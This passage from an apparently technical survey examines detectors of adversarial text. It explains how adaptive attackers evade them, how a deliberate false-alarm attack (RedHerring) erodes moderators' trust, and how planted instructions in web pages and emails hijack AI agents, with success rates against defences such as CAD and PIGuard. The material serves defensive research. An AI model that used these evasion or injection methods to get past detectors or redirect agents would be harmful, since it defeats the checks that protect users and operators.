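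An operator could send flagged messages to a second, slower detector. If it also caught 98% of attacks and flagged 10% of clean messages, and its errors were independent of the first detector's, about 96 attacks and 999 clean messages would remain flagged, and precision would rise to 9%. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because many detectors wrongly flag the same fragile clean texts. The extra computation would be modest, since the slower detector would examine only about a tenth of the traffic.

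The share of attacks also varies by service and over time. During a coordinated campaign against a forum, one message in ten might be an attack, and about half of the detector's flags would then be correct. On a quiet day, nearly all the flags from the same detector at the same threshold would be false alarms.

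## Attackers who know the defence

The benchmark detection rates all come from static attacks, which ignore the detector. On a real service, an attacker whose posts keep disappearing will look for versions that the detector lets through. Let F be the victim classifier, D the detector and y the correct label of a text x. The adaptive attacker wants an altered text x′ that still means the same to a reader and satisfies

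F(x′) ≠ y and D(x′) = clean

The second condition can change the results a great deal. In the earlier example, a static attack fooled the classifier on 720 of 900 texts, and the detector caught 576 of those, leaving 144 successes. If the attacker keeps searching and finds an unflagged version of half of the 576, the successes rise to 432, or from 16% to 48% of attempts. A static test would not reveal this, because the detector would still catch 80% of the static examples.

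The simplest adaptation is to raise the classifier's confidence in the wrong label, as the far-boundary attacks do. This requires no access to the detector. An attacker who can also query the detector can check every candidate against it.

### Ten detectors and thirteen defences

Researchers first studied this problem in image classifiers. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors of adversarial images against attackers with three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the detector, so the attack is static. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector's parameters. A limited-knowledge attacker knows how the defender trained the detector but cannot access it, so they develop the attack on a copy they train themselves.

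Even against the zero-knowledge attacker, six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed, partly because some designers had tested only weak attacks. Against the perfect-knowledge attacker, five added no robustness, three added a little, and the other two helped only on simple images.

One of the ten was a classifier trained with an extra label for adversarial images. On handwritten digits, it detected 98.5% of unseen adversarial examples that had been made without taking the detector into account. When Carlini and Wagner attacked it directly, they succeeded on every image. The altered digits were only about 10% further from the originals than those that fooled the undefended classifier (an average distance of 2.26 compared with 2.05). The classifier had learned to recognise the output of one kind of attack, and attacks designed to evade detection produced different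 output.

Researchers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no new defences were tested this way in 2017, but one third were in 2018 and nearly all were by 2020. They examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, almost all of which had passed their designers' own adaptive tests. They defeated all thirteen, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of an undefended model. The designers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the designers of the other did not reply.

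Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. The designers had often reused an attack that had beaten some earlier defence, without asking what would have to change for the new one. Tramèr and colleagues draw several principles from this:

- attack the whole defended system, and find out which of its components the defence really depends on;
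- make sure that the quantity the search tries to increase measures progress towards success;
- try more than one search method, and give each enough steps;
- if the defence is random, average its answers over repeated runs.

They also conclude that no fixed program can do this job, because each defence needs an attack designed for it.

Some text defences have failed in the same way. Raina and colleagues' "illusion of robustness" violated the second principle, because the model's extreme confidence gave the attack's search almost nothing to guide it.

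The image results do not automatically apply to text. The thirteen defences claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the model, who can follow gradients through continuous pixel values. An attacker who can only submit texts has less information and a limited supply of synonyms, and may run out of substitutions before finding a text that passes. The image results are better evidence that a defence which survives its designers' own attack may still fail against someone who studies it for longer.

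### A robust detector implies a robust classifier

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that anyone who has a detector that withstands changes of a given size could, with unlimited computing time, build a classifier that withstands changes of half that size. This limits the advantage a detector gains from being able to refuse a suspicious text without working out its correct label.

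Let d measure the distance between two texts, and let g be a classifier combined with a detector, which returns either a label or "reject". For a text x with correct label y, g is robust at distance ε if two conditions hold:

- g(x) = y, so the system accepts the original and labels it correctly;
- for every text z with d(x, z) ≤ ε, g(z) is either y or "reject".

The first condition rules out a system that rejects everything. Tramèr uses g to build a classifier h that always gives a label:

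1. Run g on the incoming text z. If g accepts z, return its label.
2. If g rejects z, search all texts within ε/2 of z for a text u that g accepts, and return g(u).
3. If there is no such text, return a random label.

The claim is that if g is robust on x at distance ε, then h labels correctly every z within ε/2 of x. If g accepts z, its label must be y, because z is well within ε of x. If g rejects z, the search in step 2 must find something, because the original x is itself within ε/2 of z and g accepts it. The search may come across some other text u first. But by the triangle inequality, which holds for any true distance,

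d(x, u) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, u) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

So u is within ε of x. Since g accepts u, its label for u must also be y. Therefore h returns y in every case.

For example, suppose that every word belongs to a fixed group of nine interchangeable synonyms, and let d be the number of words in which two texts differ. Suppose also that a system is robust to six word swaps on a positive review, and that an attacker swaps three words. If the system rejects the result, h tries every version within three swaps of it. One of these is the original review. Another might keep the attacker's three swaps and change three other words, but it is still only six swaps from the original, so if the system accepts it, the label must be "positive". If the attacker had made four swaps, h could have reached a text seven swaps from the original, where the system's robustness guarantees nothing.

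The same argument appears in the theory of error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect six errors can correct three.

The search makes h impractical. A 20-word review has about 596,000 versions within three swaps, and a 161-word review, the median length on IMDB, has about 350 million. The system would have to examine these versions until it found one it accepted. The numbers would be far larger if any dictionary word could replace any other.

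Tramèr nevertheless considers the result a useful check on published claims. Researchers don't know how to make classifiers more robust by spending more computing time on each input, and the evidence suggests that robustness is limited more by training data. Building h takes no more data than building g. A claim about a detector should therefore be about as surprising as the corresponding claim about a classifier with half the range. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors of adversarial images. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known, although none of the papers had claimed such a breakthrough. Carlini and Wagner in 2017, and Tramèr and colleagues in 2020, had already broken many of these detectors.

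Conversely, a classifier that is robust to three swaps can be used to build a detector, which rejects any text for which some version within three swaps gets a different label. Suppose an attacker makes six swaps and the classifier mislabels the result. Undoing three of them gives a text that is three swaps from both the original and the attacked version. The classifier labels this text correctly because it is robust to three swaps, so the label differs from that of the attacked text and the detector rejects the attack. However, the detector also rejects clean texts on which the classifier isn't robust. A certified classifier can approximate this detector by rejecting every text it cannot certify.

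### When similarity is not a distance

The proof works for word swaps because the number of differing words obeys the triangle inequality, but measures of similarity in meaning may not. Morris and colleagues describe how text attacks commonly enforce similarity of meaning by requiring a minimum cosine similarity between the vectors that represent two words or two sentences. Suppose three sentences have vectors at angles of 0°, 30° and 60°. If distance is 1 minus the cosine, the first and second sentences are 0.13 apart, as are the second and third, but the first and third are 0.50 apart. That is more than the sum of the two smaller distances, 0.27, so the triangle inequality fails and the proof does not apply.

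Measuring the angle itself would fix this example, since 30° plus 30° is 60°. A reader's judgement that two texts "mean the same" is harder to fix. In the earlier chain from "funny" through "comical" and "silly" to "foolish", each word may pass as a synonym of the next, but a critic who calls a film foolish is not calling it funny. The reduction therefore supports a precise conclusion about a detector that claims to withstand a set number of word swaps, but much less can be concluded about one that claims to withstand any change that preserves meaning.

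### When the attacker can query the detector

Wang and colleagues ran one of the few direct comparisons of static and adaptive attacks on text detectors. They attacked a convolutional network on AG News, first alone and then together with a detector, either RS&V, which is their own, or FGWS. RS&V replaces random words with synonyms and takes a vote over 25 variants, while FGWS replaces rare words with common ones. The table shows accuracy after each defence has corrected the texts it flags. The PSO attack searches for combinations of substitutions, and the HLA attack uses only the predicted labels. Accuracy on clean articles was about 91% with either defence.

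| Attack | No defence | FGWS, static | FGWS, adaptive | RS&V, static | RS&V, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search | 43.6% | 76.2% | 48.3% | 84.1% | 83.3% |
| PWWS | 37.1% | 75.8% | 45.4% | 85.1% | 81.4% |
| PSO | 36.4% | 76.2% | 42.7% | 86.8% | 84.8% |
| TextFooler | 24.8% | 77.5% | 50.7% | 86.0% | 85.0% |
| HLA | 41.9% | 80.0% | 50.9% | 88.1% | 89.4% |

(Wang and colleagues give 24.8% in one table and 34.8% in another for TextFooler without a defence. The average they report fits 24.8%.)

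FGWS raised accuracy by an average of 40 percentage points against static attacks, but by only 11 against adaptive ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the attacker avoids rare words. Mozes and colleagues had found that attacks limited to synonyms as common as the original words succeed much less often, but evading FGWS probably doesn't require so strict a limit. The detector replaces only words below a fixed frequency, so a substitute can be much rarer than the original and still go undetected.

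RS&V lost only about one point on average. It always returns the label that wins its vote, whether or not it flags the text, so the attacker had to make the vote itself wrong. An operator who rejected flagged texts instead of correcting them would be even harder to fool, because the attacker would need the classifier and the vote to agree on a wrong label.

Wang and colleagues credit the result to randomness, because RS&V draws new synonyms each time and so gives the attacker's search inconsistent answers. The HLA row supports this explanation but also exposes a weakness in the test. An attacker who can query the detector can always ignore it and run the static attack, so access should never make an attack less successful. Yet accuracy under HLA rose from 88.1% to 89.4% when the attacker could query the detector. The difference is small and may be chance, but it is consistent with noise having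 misled the search. Wang and colleagues do not report averaging repeated answers, as Tramèr and colleagues recommend for random defences. Their figures show that five standard attacks fail against RS&V, but not how it would fare against an attack designed for it.

The adaptive test excludes DISP because running its two extra BERT models for every candidate took too much computation, so the comparison has only static results for DISP.

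Hassan and colleagues tested Con-Detect under three threat models, in which the attacker does not know about the detector, knows about it, or adapts to it. They ran the TextBugger, TextFooler and PWWS attacks on several kinds of classifier. Con-Detect cut the attack success rate from 100% to 0% in the best cases but only to about 70% in the worst. Even then, the attacker needed twice as many queries and changed 50% more words. They conclude from this that the detector is hard to evade.

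That conclusion is too favourable to a detector that can miss seven attacks in ten. Doubling the queries is little extra work for an automated attacker. TextFooler, which needed 166 queries for a short film review, would need about 332. The extra word changes are a more serious obstacle, because each one makes the text more likely to read badly or lose its original meaning.

### TextDefense against nine attacks

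Shen and colleagues tested TextDefense more broadly. It flags a text if deleting individual words changes the classifier's confidence too much. They assumed an attacker who knows about the detector and wants to evade it, but who can change at most 20% of the words because the text has to stay readable. They ran nine attacks on each text, including typo attacks, synonym attacks and two that take their words from a language model. The last column of the table gives the share of texts on which all nine failed.

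| Threshold | Clean texts flagged | TextFooler succeeds | PWWS succeeds | BERT-Attack succeeds | Texts that resist all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 82.9% | 81.3% | 61.3% | 8.2% |
| 0.07 | 9% | 36.7% | 31.7% | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| 0.06 | 11% | 30.8% | 23.3% | 20.0% | 53.4% |
| 0.05 | 14% | 21.0% | 16.3% | 14.6% | 64.6% |
| 0.04 | 17% | 11.0% | 7.9% | 8.3% | 75.0% |

The last column is the most informative, because an attacker can try several methods and keep whichever works. At the strictest threshold, no single attack succeeded on more than about 11% of texts, but 25% of texts were vulnerable to at least one of the nine attacks. At the loosest threshold, 55% were.

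Shen and colleagues do not explain how the attacks took the detector into account. The search must have continued after the first label flip until it found a text that TextDefense did not flag, or reached the limit on changed words. If they had only run ordinary attacks and discarded the flagged results, which would make the test static, the success rates would have been near zero, because TextDefense caught 100% of the ordinary TextBugger and TextFooler examples that they used for tuning, at a threshold of 0.04. Instead, the two attacks succeeded on 7.5% and 11.0% of texts.

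It is unclear whether the search used the detector's score or only its verdict. From the verdict, an attacker learns only whether a candidate passes, while the score also shows which of two flagged candidates is closer to passing, so a greedy search can improve step by step. If the attacks used only the verdict, an attacker with the score would probably succeed more often, leaving fewer than 75% of texts resistant.

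The 75% may also include texts that TextDefense had flagged before any attack. At that threshold, it flags about 17% of clean texts. If Shen and colleagues counted those texts as resistant, the system could be both accepting the original and protecting it from attack for as few as 58% of texts, or 36% at the threshold of 0.07. Tramèr's definition of robustness counts rejections of clean texts as failures.

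Despite these reservations, TextDefense protects against this kind of attacker. It raised the share of resistant texts from 8% to at least a third, and tuning its threshold required data from only two of the nine attacks, TextBugger and TextFooler.

### Comparing detection with adversarial training

Shen and colleagues also compared TextDefense with two kinds of robust training: DNE, which trains on mixtures of synonyms, and A2T, which trains on the output of a cheap attack. These are the attack success rates, with the average share of words changed in brackets:

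| Defence | TextBugger | TextFooler | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9% (28%) | 94.7% (10%) | 92.2% (8%) |
| DNE | 75.4% (32%) | 82.9% (10%) | 76.2% (7%) |
| A2T | 66.5% (29%) | 86.6% (15%) | 85.5% (10%) |
| TextDefense | 54.2% (42%) | 59.5% (15%) | 45.8% (12%) |

The success rates against TextDefense are about twice those in the nine-attack test, although Shen and colleagues say that they used the same threshold, 0.06. TextFooler, for instance, succeeds on 59.5% of texts here, compared with 30.8% in that test. The rates are higher evidently because Shen and colleagues dropped the 20% limit on changed words for this comparison. TextBugger changed 42% of the words on average (see the figures in brackets), which the limit would have prevented. Dropping the limit also explains why the attacks did better on the undefended classifier.

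Much of the protection in the nine-attack test therefore comes from the limit, which is more realistic for some attackers than for others. Fake reviews have to stay readable, but someone disguising abuse may accept clumsier text.

All three attacks succeeded least often against TextDefense, but the comparison favours it in two ways. It flags 11% of clean texts at this threshold, whereas the retrained classifiers give every text a label. It also has an easier task, because it only has to refuse an attacked text, while a retrained classifier has to label it correctly. Tramèr's result suggests that detecting changes of a given size is roughly as hard as classifying correctly after changes half as large, so a fairer comparison would let the attacker change twice as many words against TextDefense as against a retrained classifier.

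### False alarms on purpose

An attacker can also leave the classifier alone and target people's trust in the detector. Jonathan Rusert, in *RedHerring Attack*, considers a website where a classifier checks every post and a detector checks the posts that pass. When the detector raises a flag, a human moderator looks at the text and at both verdicts. The attacker alters a text so that

D(x′) = attack and F(x′) = y

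while a reader still understands it as before. A moderator who keeps seeing flags on texts that the classifier labelled correctly may start to ignore the detector, or the company may switch it off.

The attack adds words that a BERT model predicts from the context, and keeps those that make the detector more likely to flag the text while the classifier still labels it correctly. Rusert tested it on four datasets with several classifiers and the detectors WDR, FGWS and UAPAD. Detection accuracy here is the share of texts that the detector leaves unflagged, measured before and after the attack. The table shows the average change in percentage points.

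| Detector | Detection accuracy | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WDR | −38.7 | +3.0 |
| FGWS | −62.3 | +7.8 |
| UAPAD | −39.0 | +7.7 |

In the most extreme case, FGWS left 86.5% of IMDB reviews unflagged before the attack and 9.1% after it. The classifiers became more accurate because the search rejected words that caused errors but kept any that happened to correct one. WDR's accuracy fell by 20 points on IMDB and by about 54 on the two sets of short film reviews, where one added word makes up a larger share of the text.

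Rusert then showed three people 120 texts with the verdicts of the classifier and the detector, and asked whether an attack was taking place. The majority agreed with the detector on 87% of unaltered texts, 67% of PWWS texts and 41% of RedHerring texts. The annotators agreed only moderately with one another, and there were just 40 texts of each kind, so these percentages are rough.

### Is such a flag an error?

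Rusert counts every flag on a RedHerring text as a false positive. This follows from defining an adversarial example by its effect on the classifier, which still labels these texts correctly. But somebody altered the text with a program designed to manipulate the moderation system, so the flag is correct if the detector's job is to find tampering. The annotators were similarly divided, with a majority seeing an attack in about four of every ten texts.

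A flagged RedHerring text wastes moderators' time if they only want to know whether the label is wrong, but it is useful evidence if they want to know who is probing the system. At 30 seconds per flag, 1,000 such posts would take more than eight hours to check, and moderators could miss a real attack in the meantime.

One of Rusert's examples fits the threat model poorly. In it, the classifier recognises a post as hate speech and the detector also flags it, so moderators stop trusting the detector. On the website described, the classifier could reject that post before it reached the detector. The more plausible threat is someone who floods the site with harmless posts that the detector flags.

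As a simple remedy, Rusert proposes accepting the detector's flag only when the classifier's confidence is below a set level. On AG News, with that level at about 0.9, the accuracy of FGWS on RedHerring texts rose from 34.9% to 82.6%, but the share of PWWS attacks it caught fell from 96.8% to 88.9%. The results for WDR were similar but slightly weaker. Rusert left UAPAD out of this test because it returns no detection probability.

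The confidence check lets far-boundary attacks through, because any adversarial text that the classifier mislabels with more than 90% confidence now passes even if the detector flags it. Yin and colleagues produced such texts on AG News with only about 10% more queries than ordinary attacks needed. An operator who adds the check therefore trades exposure to one adaptive attack for exposure to a worse one, which causes a wrong label rather than just an unnecessary flag.

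Retraining WDR on RedHerring texts helped little. Against a fresh attack on short film reviews, its accuracy rose from 11.0% to 16.4% with RoBERTa and from 2.8% to 11.6% with ALBERT.

### Adaptive tests in 2026

Zhu and colleagues report no adaptive test of RTD-Guard. All their adversarial examples come from Yoo and colleagues' benchmark, which predates the detector by four years, so none were designed to evade it. The high detection rates, and the comparisons with other detectors on the same examples, therefore don't measure how well RTD-Guard detects attacks by someone who knows how it works.

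Some of those results are still mildly reassuring. RTD-Guard caught 98% of BAE's examples on AG News, so an attacker can't evade it merely by taking fluent words from a language model. But Zhu and colleagues base the method partly on the idea that attacks push a text only just past the decision boundary, and they did not test attacks that go further. Keeping the detector secret would not protect it much, because it uses ELECTRA's discriminator exactly as Google published it. An attacker could run an identical copy and would then be in a stronger position than Carlini and Wagner's limited-knowledge attacker.

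An adaptive evaluation of RTD-Guard would take little compute, because the detector needs only two classifier runs per text. The TextFooler attack used an average of 1,134 queries per IMDB review, so checking every candidate with RTD-Guard would take about 2,270 classifier runs. Checking them with TextDefense on all words would take more than 200,000. On a live service, the operator would pay for those runs, since the attacker only submits texts.

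A 2026 detector for a neighbouring problem shows what fuller reporting looks like. AI agents read web pages and emails while they carry out a user's request, and an attacker can hide instructions in those texts, such as an order to send money. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, built a detector called CAD that labels each sentence as harmless or malicious and removes the malicious ones before the agent reads the text. Like the word-deletion detectors, CAD measures what changes when part of the text is missing. If φ turns a text into a vector, q is the user's request and s is the document, the detector receives

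φ(q, s) − φ(q, s without the sentence)

together with the vector of the sentence on its own. An order to transfer money may be normal in a banking task and suspicious in a hotel search, and the difference captures some of that context.

Liu and colleagues tested CAD and ten other defences against a fixed attack and an automated adaptive attack, which repeatedly rewrites the hidden instruction based on how the defended agent responds. AgentDojo and AgentDyn are sets of simulated tasks, and AgentDyn is the harder of the two. The table gives attack success rates for an agent running on GPT-4o-mini.

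| Defence | AgentDojo, static | AgentDojo, adaptive | AgentDyn, static | AgentDyn, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 52.5% | 50.0% | 35.1% |
| PromptLocate | 43.8% | 21.0% | 47.2% | 33.6% |
| DataFilter | 12.8% | 33.8% | 22.4% | 31.8% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 26.7% | 4.2% | 17.8% |
| CAD | 0.0% | 8.0% | 3.5% | 8.6% |

CAD and PIGuard would have looked equal in a static test on AgentDojo, where no attacks succeeded against either. Under the adaptive attack, more than three times as many attacks succeeded against PIGuard as against CAD.

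The table also shows that the automated adaptive attack did worse than the fixed attack on undefended agents and on PromptLocate. An attacker can always use the fixed attack instead, so the higher figure in each pair is the better estimate of the risk, and even that is a minimum. The automated attack's weaker results fit Tramèr and colleagues' view that a good adaptive attack has to be designed for the particular defence.

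Liu and colleagues further reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks against CAD by training it on malicious instructions paraphrased by a language model. On AgentDojo, the rate fell to zero, with a modest drop in the share of tasks the agent completed. Because the paraphrases were not optimised against the detector, this training took much less computation than running adaptive attacks throughout. In simulated banking tasks, it blocked many more attacks with almost no loss of usefulness, but in tasks on the software platform GitHub, it blocked few more and made the agent noticeably less useful.
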